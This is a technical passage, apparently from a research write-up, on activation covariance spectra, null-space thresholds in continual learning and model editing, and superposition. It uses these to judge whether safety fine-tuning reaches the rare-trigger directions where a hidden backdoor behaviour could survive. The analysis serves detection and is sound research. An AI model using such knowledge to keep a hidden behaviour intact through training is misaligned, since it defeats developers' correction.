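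An activation contributes to the gradient only if an error signal reaches the layer's output at that token. Prompt tokens usually meet this condition. In the last block, the query, key and value matrices all read the same vectors, but only the key and value matrices receive an error signal at prompt tokens. The query matrix doesn't, because a prompt token's query affects only that token's own output, which the loss skips. The final prompt token is an exception, since its output predicts the first token of the response. Padding and text after the last scored token never contribute. In doubtful cases, a backward pass shows whether the token's $\delta$ is nonzero, in which case the token belongs in $C$.

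Activations drift during training, so the hook has to stay in place throughout the run to measure the $C$ in the bound. If the run is already over, computing $C$ at the first and last checkpoints shows how much $u^\top C u$ changed between them.

### Accumulating the matrix

With $d = 4{,}096$, five million activations at two bytes per number take up 41 GB for each layer. $C$ has only 16.8 million entries and fits in 134 MB at double precision, so it makes sense to add each batch's sum of $xx^\top$ to a running total and discard the activations. This takes about as much compute per token as passing the activation through one more $d \times d$ layer.

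The running total needs more precision than the activations do. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, adding a number to a total several hundred times larger leaves the total unchanged, so the sum soon stops growing. Single precision postpones that problem, but its rounding errors are around $10^{-7}$ of the largest eigenvalue, which can be larger than the smallest eigenvalues or make them negative. Double precision is safer. The activations can stay in the format of the training run, because the layer multiplies those same rounded numbers.

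Library routines for covariance or principal components subtract the mean by default, so this must be turned off. If $\Sigma$ is the ordinary covariance and $\mu$ the mean activation, then $C = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$. The extra term has rank one, so it can raise the largest eigenvalue by any amount, but for $k \ge 2$ the $k$th eigenvalue of $C$ lies between the $k$th and $(k-1)$th eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) uses a similar argument to show that the eigenvalues in its model fall off at the same rate with or without the mean. Published spectra computed after subtracting the mean are therefore still informative about the tail as a whole, but not about a particular direction $u$, because the subtraction lowers the second moment along $u$ by $(\mu\cdot u)^2$.

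Layer normalisation does not centre activations across tokens, because it subtracts the average of each token's own coordinates. An activation whose coordinates sum to zero can still be identical on every token, and the mean over tokens is then that activation. *EigenTrack* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations from activation spectra, assumes that layer normalisation does centre them and treats hidden activations as having a mean of approximately zero.

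Once $C$ is complete, computing the second moment $u^\top C u$ along a unit vector $u$ takes one matrix-vector product. The eigendecomposition takes longer, and its running time grows as $d^3$. It therefore takes about 64 times as long for an MLP's last matrix as for its first, because the last has four times as many inputs. The eigendecomposition is worth computing when $u$ mixes eigenvectors, because the second moment alone can then be very misleading.

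### Outsized tokens and error weights

In many language models, a handful of coordinates are far larger than the rest on almost every token, and the first token of a sequence or a separator may also have an extreme activation. Normalisation limits the influence of single tokens by giving them all about the same length, but the input to the last MLP matrix is usually not normalised. If one token in 500 has a squared length 10,000 times that of the others, it supplies 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues. Every other direction then looks negligible as a share of the total, though its second moment has hardly changed. Since $\eta\lambda t$ depends on the eigenvalue itself, second moments in absolute units are safer to use than shares. Deleting the tokens with extreme activations would be wrong if gradient flows through them, but computing $C$ with and without them shows which eigenvalues they account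 for.

How much such a token matters to training also depends on its error signal. A weighted matrix takes this into account:

$$C_\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\|\delta_t\|^2\,x_t x_t^\top .$$

One token's gradient along $u$ has length $\|\delta_t\|\,|x_t\cdot u|$, so $u^\top C_\delta u$ is the average square of that length. This gives another upper limit on the change from one step, $\eta\sqrt{u^\top C_\delta u}$. It is lower than $\eta\,\delta_{\text{rms}}\sqrt{u^\top C u}$ when tokens with large components along $u$ tend to have smaller errors than the rest. Tokens that can't affect the loss have zero weight, so they drop out. In safety data made up mostly of refusals that the model already gives, a few tokens to which the model gives low probability may account for most of the weight, and the weighted spectrum can differ a lot from the unweighted one.

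The weighted version needs a backward pass and goes out of date faster, since errors shrink during training. Code that averages the loss over $N$ tokens returns $\delta_t/N$, so the values need to be multiplied by $N$ before comparing batches of different sizes.

### What a sample of tokens gets wrong

The bound uses the second moments of the activations over exactly the tokens in the fine-tuning set, so a developer who runs the whole set through the model has no sampling error. Estimating these moments from a subset or from similar text introduces sampling error.

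The smallest eigenvalues are the first to become inaccurate when they are computed from too few tokens. Suppose that the true second moment is 1 in every direction of a layer with $d = 4{,}096$ inputs. The eigenvalues computed from $n$ independent tokens then spread out between $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, according to the Marchenko-Pastur law from random matrix theory.

| Tokens in the sample | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
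|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 3.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

With 5,000 tokens, some directions appear to have 400 times the activation energy of others, and all of that difference is sampling error. The distortion for a given $n$ is probably worse in real text, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The bias arises because the eigendecomposition selects directions in which the activations in this particular sample are small. For a direction $u$ fixed before the sample is drawn, the sample estimate of $u^\top C u$ is unbiased.

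To detect this problem, we can split the data in half by document, which keeps closely related tokens together. We then compute the eigenvectors on one half and measure the second moment along each of them on the other. In the example with 5,000 tokens, the direction with eigenvalue 0.009 would have a second moment of about 1 on fresh data. If the held-out second moment instead matches the small eigenvalue, activations along that direction really are small in this kind of text.

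Rare features cause a different error, which a held-out half may not reveal. A feature that fires once in a million tokens is missing from about 90% of samples of 100,000 tokens, so its estimated contribution to the second moment is zero in those samples. In nearly all the others it fires once, and the estimate is ten times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but it is far off in each one. Reducing the error to about 10% would require around 100 firings, or 100 million tokens. A fine-tuning set of five million tokens would contain about five firings, and training would use all of them.

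If a feature never fires in $n$ independent tokens, its frequency is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. With 100,000 tokens, a feature of size 10 could still have a second moment of up to about 0.003.

Targeted inputs give a better answer when the condition is known. An experimenter can write or collect texts in which the feature should fire, record the activations, and find the direction $u$ and the typical size $a$. The experimenter can then run the whole fine-tuning set and compute only $x\cdot u$ for each token, which takes $d$ multiplications instead of $d^2$, and read the tokens with values near $a$ to see whether they contain the feature or only something that overlaps with it. If the trigger is unknown, the experimenter can't write targeted inputs and has only the spectrum of the full set.

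The stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, takes far fewer tokens to estimate than the tail of the spectrum. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that its relative error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{r/n}$, where $r$ is the true stable rank and $n$ is the number of tokens, so the number of tokens needed depends on $r$ and not on the width. The theorem assumes that the activations' fluctuations along every direction have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian whose scale is $K$ times the root of the second moment. For a feature that fires once in a million tokens, $K$ would have to be about 270, and the theorem requires a number of tokens proportional to $K^8$, which is more than $10^{19}$, so it gives no useful guarantee for directions this rare.

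### Why the stable rank is low

Davis and Drusvyatskiy trace the low stable rank to the mean activation. The sum of the eigenvalues is the mean squared length of the activations, and the largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the mean, so

$$\text{stable rank} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average of } \|x\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

If the input to a ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, its output has a mean square of $s^2/2$ and a mean of $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the ratio of the mean square to the squared mean is $\pi$. This ratio is the same for every unit, so $\pi$ is the limit for a layer of any width. The same calculation gives 6 for the squared ReLU.

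Their theorems establish the limit of $\pi$, up to a factor close to 1 and with high probability, in two settings. One is a single ReLU layer with any fixed weights and standard Gaussian inputs. The other is a ReLU layer at any depth, on any data, provided that its own incoming weights are freshly drawn Gaussian random numbers. A further theorem allows arbitrary fixed weights at every depth if the inputs are Gaussian and the non-linearity is the square. However, its constant exceeds 177,000 even for one layer, which is too large to be informative for a layer with a few thousand inputs. They report that they never saw such poor behaviour in experiments. For a sufficiently wide, randomly initialised ReLU transformer, the limit is $2\pi$ for the MLP activations in every block, while for the normalised hidden states it grows with the square of the layer's position.

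A fine-tuned model has neither random weights nor Gaussian inputs, so the measurements matter more than the theorems here. In a training run of NanoGPT, a small GPT-style language model, the stable rank of the MLP activations stayed at a small constant throughout, against a maximum of 3,072. The normalised hidden states behaved similarly.

Gated MLPs, which multiply the outputs of two matrices together, are an exception in the theory. With the gated unit SwiGLU and random weights, the mean activation is close to zero, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy find that the stable rank then grows in proportion to the width. The LLaMA family uses SwiGLU, so we can't rely on the mean to keep the stable rank low in these models.

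### Low stable rank does not mean many quiet directions

Training can reach many directions even when the stable rank is low. Suppose $C$ has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1. The eigenvalues sum to 2,000, so the stable rank is 2, although 1,001 eigenvalues are non-zero. In the least-squares model, 1,000 steps at the highest stable learning rate would cover 86% of the distance along each of the thousand directions with eigenvalue 1.

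This shape occurs with random ReLU features on Gaussian inputs, for which Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that $C$ has one eigenvalue proportional to the width and that all the rest lie between two fixed constants. The stable rank is tiny, but none of the remaining eigenvalues is much smaller than the others.

They also describe the other extreme, the input to the embedding table, where the stable rank is exactly 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token. It was about 26 in the NanoGPT run, so the most common token made up roughly 4% of the text. The stable rank there doesn't depend on how frequent each of the other tokens is. They note that token frequencies that followed a power law with exponent 0.86 over the vocabulary of 50,257 would produce the same value. Under that law, the second moment for the rarest token would be about 11,000 times smaller than for the most common.

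Other summaries give more weight to the tail. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The entropy rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after each is divided by their sum. For the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 1,000, the participation ratio is 4 and the entropy rank is 63. All these measures agree only when the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

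### Published spectra of language models

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained LLaMA-style models with eight different MLP widths on web text and measured the vectors that enter the last MLP matrix. They subtracted the mean. The table shows two of the widths, four and eight times the width of the hidden state.

| Model size (parameters) | Inputs to the layer | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
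|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 2,048 | 13 | 338 |
| 70 million | 4,096 | 46 | 975 |
| 130 million | 3,072 | 25 | 582 |
| 130 million | 6,144 | 53 | 1,257 |
| 250 million | 3,072 | 29 | 717 |
| 250 million | 6,144 | 80 | 1,777 |

The stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio, and adding the mean back can raise the stable rank by at most 1. It is therefore at most about 26 for the 130-million-parameter model with 3,072 inputs. So trained gated MLPs can also have a low stable rank, even though their mean activation is near zero at initialisation. The entropy rank is about 20 times larger than the participation ratio, which suggests a long tail of directions with small but nonzero variance. When Jha and Reagen widened the MLP, most of the added capacity went into that tail.

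They describe the spectrum by a power law, with the $k$th eigenvalue proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, and report that $\alpha$ is typically 1.1 to 1.3 in models such as LLaMA. At $\alpha = 1.2$ and 3,072 inputs, the largest eigenvalue holds 21.8% of the total, the smaller half of the eigenvalues together hold 3.3%, and the last eigenvalue is about 15,000 times smaller than the first. Under plain gradient descent on least squares, 1,000 steps at the highest stable learning rate would cover 26% of the distance to the solution along the middle direction and 12% along the last. Adding the mean back can only raise the largest eigenvalue, which would lower both percentages. If real spectra follow this power law down to the smallest eigenvalue, training still changes such a layer along its lowest-variance directions, but slowly.

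The end of the spectrum is also the part researchers most readily dismiss. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law for token embeddings from token frequencies, then models the tail as white noise. This may be adequate for studying low-precision storage, but it discards the part that matters for a rare trigger, since by the same derivation the smallest eigenvalues come from the rarest tokens.

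Published spectra for larger models aren't always of a layer's inputs. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds a low stable rank for the queries, keys and values in every layer of LLaMA 70B. These are the outputs of the three matrices, so their spectrum depends on the weights as well as the inputs. If a weight matrix maps an input direction to zero, that direction doesn't contribute to the output, however much activation energy it has. Definitions of rank also differ. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) doesn't subtract the mean, but it computes entropy rank from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This makes the spectrum look flatter and the rank higher than in Jha and Reagen's version. The paper also averages over batches, and the rank of a batch can't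 exceed the number of tokens in it.

Two models that perform equally well can have different activation spectra, so a spectrum measured on one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, compared models of 12 to 48 layers, the largest with 3.57 billion parameters, on a fixed pool of held-out text. Runs that reached the same loss with different batch sizes had systematically different spectra, whereas repeating a run with a new random seed changed the spectrum much less. They fit the slope separately for different ranges of eigenvalues, such as the 100th to the 200th, and use later ranges for larger models. All these measurements used general text. A fine-tuning set of refusals or short instructions covers a much narrower range of topics, and its spectrum may have a far weaker tail than any of the published ones.

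## Deciding which directions count as unseen

The spectrum of a large dataset usually falls off gradually, with no gap between seen and unseen directions, apart from the few eigenvalues that the architecture forces to zero. Calling some directions unseen therefore requires a threshold. The directions whose second moment falls below it make up the *approximate null space*.

Researchers in continual learning and model editing also choose such thresholds, but for a different purpose. In continual learning, they train one network on a series of tasks and try to keep it from losing performance on earlier ones. In model editing, they change single facts in a language model and try to leave everything else unchanged. Both fields have methods based on the null space, and both had to approximate it.

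### The bound in reverse

To study a hidden behaviour, we need to know how far new training moves the weights along a direction that is rare in the *new* data. Continual learning instead uses directions that are rare in the *old* data. It can let training move the weights a long way along these directions because the old inputs have almost no component there, so their outputs hardly change.

A typical method computes the second-moment matrix $C_{\text{old}}$ of each layer from the old data, collects the eigenvectors below the threshold as the columns of a matrix $U_0$, and replaces every proposed update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W U_0 U_0^\top$. This removes the part of the update that acts on high-energy directions. If none of the remaining directions has a second moment above $\tau$, the average squared change in the layer's output on the old data satisfies

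$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\, C_{\text{old}}\,\Delta W^\top\right) \le \tau\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the projected update.

If the null spaces are exact, the protection extends to the whole network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove this layer by layer in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*. The first layer's inputs are the raw data, and the update does not change its outputs for old data. The second layer therefore receives the same activations for that data as before, so its null space is still valid, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Approximate null spaces weaken every step of this proof, because each layer's outputs shift a little and the next layer's activations drift away from the ones that determined its $U_0$.

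When such a method works, it shows that large weight changes along low-energy directions can leave a network's ordinary behaviour intact. The same changes can overwrite a hidden behaviour if its trigger is rare in the old data, because the trigger's direction is then one of those along which the method can change the weights.

### How each method draws the line

Saha and colleagues set the threshold as a share of the total energy. After each task, they pass a random sample of its training data through the network, sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and protect the first $k$ eigenvectors, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

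$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i \;\ge\; \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i .$$

For later tasks, the method first counts the energy along directions it already protects, then adds new directions only until the total reaches $\epsilon$ again. A test on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels set $\epsilon$ to 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the others. The first layer held 87% of the parameters, and the lower value left it more room to learn.

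Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2023), in *CovarNav*, apply the same rule to unlearning, where an image classifier must lose one class and keep the rest. They use an approximate null space because projection would cancel every update if the exact null space were empty. They set the share to 0.9 on VGGFace2, a set of faces, but to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In principle, a share of 1.0 allows updates only along exactly null directions. In single precision, though, the running share rounds to 1 once the remainder is below about $3\times10^{-8}$ of the total, so rounding error may have set the threshold in practice.

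Wang and colleagues' method, Adam-NSCL, instead sets the threshold relative to the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$. It frees a direction if $\lambda \le a\lambda_{\min}$, where $a$ is 10 or 30 in the main experiments. (Their pseudocode uses a strict inequality, which matters only when an eigenvalue equals the threshold.) The threshold therefore depends on the eigenvalue that a small sample or rounding distorts most. If even one unit is permanently dormant, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero, and the rule frees only directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero, even if many others are close to zero. In one layer of their CIFAR-100 network, the smallest eigenvalue is about $2\times10^{-8}$ and the largest is about 100, a range too wide for single precision to resolve.

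In the 2026 method NESS, the threshold for each direction is relative to the total energy. Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, free a direction if its singular value in the matrix $X$ of old activations is at most $\varepsilon_1\|X\|_F$. Squaring both sides and dividing by the number of activations turns this into

$$\lambda \;\le\; \varepsilon_1^2 \sum_{j}\lambda_j .$$

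NESS performed best with $\varepsilon_1$ at 0.001 or 0.0005. At 0.001, a free direction may hold at most a millionth of the total energy, so 4,000 free directions would hold at most 0.4% together. NESS also builds the constraint into the weights. It writes the update as a product of two matrices, as LoRA does, but fixes one to the free directions and trains only the other, $V$, so the update stays in the subspace whichever optimiser is used.

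Pham and colleagues prove that the layer's output for any old input changes by at most $\varepsilon_1\|X\|_F\|V\|$. This limit loosens as the dataset grows. If $N$ activations have a root-mean-square length $r$, then $\|X\|_F = r\sqrt N$, so with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.001$ and a million activations the limit is $r\|V\|$. Any update of norm $\|V\|$ would meet that limit on an input of typical length, even without a projection. The average squared change, however, stays below $\varepsilon_1^2r^2\|V\|_F^2$ for any $N$. With a large dataset, the method therefore keeps the average change small, but the output for a rare input with a large component along a free direction can still change a lot.

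AlphaEdit is a model-editing method that updates the last matrix of an MLP block. Model-editing methods treat this matrix as a store of facts, in which the incoming activation is a key and the output is the value. AlphaEdit projects its updates onto a null space computed from the keys $K_0$ of a fixed sample of facts to preserve. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes this space as the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with "numerically zero" eigenvalues. In practice, this requires an absolute threshold for zero, whose effect depends on the scale of the eigenvalues. Doubling the length of every activation quadruples the eigenvalues, and because $K_0K_0^\top$ is a sum over keys, ten times as many keys of the same kind raise them about tenfold. Either change can push a direction out of the null space even though its share of the energy is the same.

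Orthogonal Weights Modification (OWM), an earlier continual-learning method, has no cut at all. Wang and colleagues give its projector as $P = I - A(A^\top A + \beta I)^{-1}A^\top$, where the columns of $A$ are the old activations and $\beta$ is a small positive number. Along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the matrix $AA^\top$ has eigenvalue $N\lambda$, so $P$ multiplies the update by

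$$1-\frac{N\lambda}{N\lambda+\beta} \;=\; \frac{\beta}{\beta+N\lambda}.$$

This weighting keeps nearly all of the update along directions where $N\lambda$ is far below $\beta$, half where $N\lambda$ equals $\beta$, and almost none where $N\lambda$ is far above $\beta$. Statisticians call it a ridge weighting.

### Old tasks and new ones in image networks

Wang and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 10 or 20 tasks, and the classes of TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, into 25. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the tasks in order, without access to earlier data. After the last task, they measured the network's average accuracy over all tasks and how much its accuracy on each earlier task had changed since it learned that task.

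| Benchmark | $a$ | Accuracy, Adam-NSCL | Change on earlier tasks | Accuracy, OWM | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 10 | 73.8% | −1.6 points | 68.9% | −1.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 30 | 76.0% | −3.7 points | 68.5% | −3.4 points |
| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 10 | 58.3% | −6.1 points | 50.0% | −3.6 points |

In the layers plotted for the ten-task run, the free directions together held less than 5% of the energy, yet the network learned nine further tasks while losing only 1.6 points on the old ones. Some of the learning took place outside these directions, since each task had its own output layer and the batch-normalisation parameters could change under a penalty. Even so, low-energy directions evidently have enough capacity for substantial new behaviour that hardly shows on ordinary inputs, as a hidden behaviour would require.

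Freeing more directions steadily weakened the protection. On TinyImageNet, raising $a$ from 10 to 50 nearly doubled the loss on earlier tasks, from 6.1 to 11.6 points, while the final average accuracy peaked at $a = 20$. On the ten-task version of CIFAR-100, the loss on earlier tasks also grew, from 1.6 to 3.0 points, but the average accuracy kept rising. The best threshold here is a compromise between remembering earlier tasks and learning new ones, and it differs between benchmarks. Persistence involves no such compromise, so there is no particular reason to expect a threshold tuned this way to suit it.

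Saha and colleagues measured changes in layer outputs more directly, by multiplying the total weight change by the first task's old activations. These output changes clustered more tightly around zero as $\epsilon$ rose. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, and on ten CIFAR-100 tasks their network reached 72.5% accuracy with no measurable forgetting. After five unrelated datasets, however, the method had closed off 78% of the gradient space, and once all of it is closed off, the network can't learn anything more.

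On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, OWM lost 30 points on earlier tasks in the five-layer network that Saha and colleagues used, but 1.9 points in the ResNet-18. The two studies used different networks, but part of the gap may also come from the threshold, because Wang and colleagues report that $\beta$ was hard to tune for each layer.

*CovarNav* reports results with and without projection. On CIFAR-10, where the share was 1.0, the network scored 89.02% with projection on test images of the classes it was meant to keep, and 88.98% after the same relabelling without projection. Projection made little difference there because relabelling alone did almost no damage. On VGGFace2, where the share was 0.9, projection raised the score from 77.9% to 81.0%, but accuracy on the class to be forgotten was then 3% instead of zero.

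NESS lost less than 1 point on earlier tasks, on average, in all three image benchmarks over five random seeds. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 72.5%, compared with 71.6% for the energy-share rule in the same tests and 76.0% for the most accurate competitor. Pham and colleagues report that a high $\varepsilon_1$ leads to severe forgetting and a very low one may keep the network from learning new tasks. They call tuning it an open problem.

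### Where preservation breaks down in language models

AlphaEdit's developers tested it on up to 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan tested it on up to 10,000. They made the edits in batches of 100. In the CounterFact benchmark, each edit replaces a true fact with a false one, such as a different capital for France. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one. Specificity is the share of prompts about related facts on which the model's prediction stays the same. The cells give efficacy and then specificity, in per cent.

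| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

At 2,000 edits, the results for the three models tested in the original paper match the published figures. Nearly all the edits succeeded, but specificity had already fallen by 8 to 21 points. The projection protects only the keys in $K_0$ and inputs that share their directions, and the key for a related fact can have a sizeable component outside those directions. Specificity didn't fall for these three models on ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, so the measured damage depends on which neighbouring facts a test covers.

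By 5,000 edits, efficacy was close to 50% in all four models, about what choosing randomly between the two answers would give. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have filled the null space. That doesn't explain why GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, because further edits can't free space in it. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is genuine or an evaluation artefact.

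A long chain of edits causes other problems for AlphaEdit. It computes its null space once, from one sample of preserved facts, and protects earlier edits only through a penalty in the fitting objective. EvoEdit (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) projects each edit away from both the original knowledge and the previously edited knowledge. This gives earlier edits the same kind of protection as the original knowledge, but presumably each edit leaves less room for the next.

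Behaviour that no edit targeted also got worse. Llama3-8B's F1 score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the released code was responsible.

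Among newer models, efficacy on CounterFact after 2,000 edits was 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 48.9% in Phi-3 and 45.3% in Gemma-2. The conjectured causes of the low scores are unrelated to the threshold. In Phi-3, merged weight matrices may interfere with the step that locates a fact. Gemma-2 normalises the MLP's output again, so an edit no longer adds to the hidden state in the way the method assumes.

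### The rules on a known spectrum

The five-eigenvalue example shows how well these thresholds would predict persistence. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, training had covered 100% of the distance along the directions with eigenvalues 100 and 10, 99.3% along the direction with eigenvalue 1, 39.4% along the one with eigenvalue 0.1, and 4.9% along the one with eigenvalue 0.01.

| Rule | Setting | Eigenvalues it counts as unseen | Most distance covered along any of them |
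|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total energy | 90% | 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 100% |
| Share of total energy | 99% | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 99.3% |
| Share of total energy | 99.9% | 0.1, 0.01 | 39.4% |
| Multiple of smallest eigenvalue | $a = 10$ | 0.1, 0.01 | 39.4% |
| Limit relative to total energy | $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ | 0.01 | 4.9% |
| Limit relative to total energy | $\varepsilon_1 = 0.001$ | none | – |
| Numerically zero | – | none | – |

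The 99% rule wrongly labels the direction with eigenvalue 1 unseen, although training along it is nearly complete. The two largest eigenvalues make up 110 of a total of 111.11, just over 99%, so the rule stops there and labels the remaining three directions unseen. Wang and colleagues check that the free directions hold less than 5% of the energy, but this would not catch the mistake, because these three hold only about 1%. The label may still be adequate for preserving old outputs, since a unit change along all three directions alters those outputs by a mean square of only about 1. Persistence, however, depends on how far training moves the weights, and training can run to completion along a direction that has only 1% of the energy.

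Adjusting these settings would not solve the problem, because none of the rules depends on the learning rate or the number of steps. After 10 steps, training has covered 4.9% of the distance along the direction with eigenvalue 1, but the labels in the table are the same as after 1,000 steps.

On a longer spectrum, the energy share makes large parts of a layer look untouched. With the power law at exponent 1.2 and 3,072 inputs, close to what Jha and Reagen measured in language models, nearly 2,000 directions would count as unseen under a 95% rule and about 620 under a 99% rule. Along those 620, gradient descent on least squares at the highest stable learning rate would cover 12% to 16% of the distance to the solution in 1,000 steps, so "unseen" is a rough but defensible label. After 10,000 steps, it would have covered 73% to 82%.

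### A cut on $\eta\lambda t$

In the least-squares solution, the share of the distance covered is about $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. If $f$ is the largest share that still counts as untouched, a direction is unseen when

$$\eta\lambda t \;\le\; -\ln(1-f), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda \;\le\; \frac{-\ln(1-f)}{\sum_j \eta_j},$$

where the sum runs over the learning rates of all the steps. For $f = 5\%$ the cut on $\eta\lambda t$ is 0.051, for 10% it is 0.105, and for 50% it is 0.69. In the example the learning rates add up to 5, so these become eigenvalue cuts of 0.010, 0.021 and 0.14. The first two leave only the last direction unseen, and the third adds the one with eigenvalue 0.1.

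The value of $f$ should depend on the smallest change in output that matters. If an input has component $a$ along a direction with starting distance $D$, its output changes by $faD$. If the trigger's component is 10, the starting distance is 1 and a change of 0.1 matters, then $f$ has to be 1%. The eigenvalue cutoff then falls to 0.002, and none of the five directions counts as unseen any more.

The eigenvalues need the same normalisation as the loss. Fine-tuning code often averages the loss over response tokens only, while prompt tokens still contribute to the gradient. In that case, $C$ should be the sum of $xx^\top$ over the tokens that receive an error signal, divided by the number of response tokens. Dividing by the total number of tokens would make every eigenvalue too small, so too many directions would look untouched.

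A real layer also needs a scale factor. In the least-squares example, moving the layer's output by one unit changes its error signal by one unit. In the middle of a language model, the change might be $h$ units, where $h$ depends on the later layers and shrinks as the model becomes confident, so the relevant product is $\eta h\lambda t$. A short pilot run can give a rough value for $h$, using a plot of the length of $\Delta Wv$ against $\lambda$ on logarithmic axes for each eigenvector $v$ of $C$. If the starting distances are broadly similar, the plot is flat for large eigenvalues and falls in proportion to $\lambda$ for small ones, with a bend near $1/(\eta ht)$. In the example, with all starting distances equal to 1, the movements are 1, 1, 0.99, 0.39 and 0.05. The bend is therefore between the eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and the true value of $1/(\eta t)$ is 0.2. This calibration is for plain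 gradient descent, and Adam can change the shape of the curve.

If the direction $u$ is known, each eigenvector's part of $u$ can be weighted by $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, the share of the distance left to cover, so no hard cut is needed. OWM's ridge weighting is almost the same function when $\beta/N$ equals $1/(\eta t)$. In the example, it gives 0.002, 0.02, 0.17, 0.67 and 0.95, while the true remaining shares are 0, 0, 0.007, 0.61 and 0.95. The two agree closely on the rare directions and less well in the middle. A hard cut is useful when the trigger is unknown and we want to count the directions in which one could be hidden.

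### How a wrong cut shows

A cut that is too high labels some directions unseen even though training has changed the layer along them. In the final weights, $\Delta Wv$ is then about as long for directions just below the cut as for those well above it. In continual learning, the corresponding symptom is that loss on earlier tasks grows as $a$ rises.

If the cut is too low, the layer will have barely started to change along some of the directions labeled as seen. Comparing the halfway and final checkpoints reveals this. At a constant learning rate, the layer hardly changes in the second half along directions where training has converged, but changes about as much as in the first half along directions with a small $\eta h\lambda t$. Change can also stop because the error signal has faded, so a lack of change in the second half is weaker evidence than continued change.

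If the cutoff is too high, someone who relies on safety training may dismiss training that did reach the hidden behaviour and do unnecessary further work. A cutoff that is too low gives false reassurance, because it counts directions as trained when a hidden behaviour there would be nearly intact. A high cutoff is therefore safer when the aim is to find out what training may have missed.

The number of unseen directions is also very sensitive to the cut. In a power-law spectrum with exponent 1.2, lowering the cut tenfold multiplies the number of directions above it by nearly seven, as long as the layer has that many. A claim that fine-tuning left 2,000 directions untouched therefore means little without the value of $f$ and the sum of the learning rates. Sampling error adds uncertainty near the bottom of the spectrum, and a direction whose second moment is below the cut in one half of the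 data and above it in the other can't be labelled seen or unseen.

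## Rare features that share space with common ones

The cut on $\eta\lambda t$ treats the second moment along a direction as a measure of how much training used that direction. This works for the eigenvectors of $C$ but can fail badly for a feature direction, because a language model seems to represent far more features than a layer has dimensions. Their directions overlap, so each feature that fires also produces a little activation along most of the others. A feature that never occurs in the fine-tuning data can therefore have an ordinary second moment along its direction.

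### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how this happens in very small networks. Each network compresses a list $v$ of feature values into a shorter vector $h = Ev$, then approximates the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(E^\top h + b)$. The columns of $E$ are the feature directions. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

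With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When all five were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than there are dimensions *superposition*. It causes *interference*, because an active feature also produces a component along every direction that overlaps with its own. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because they are seldom active together and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small components.

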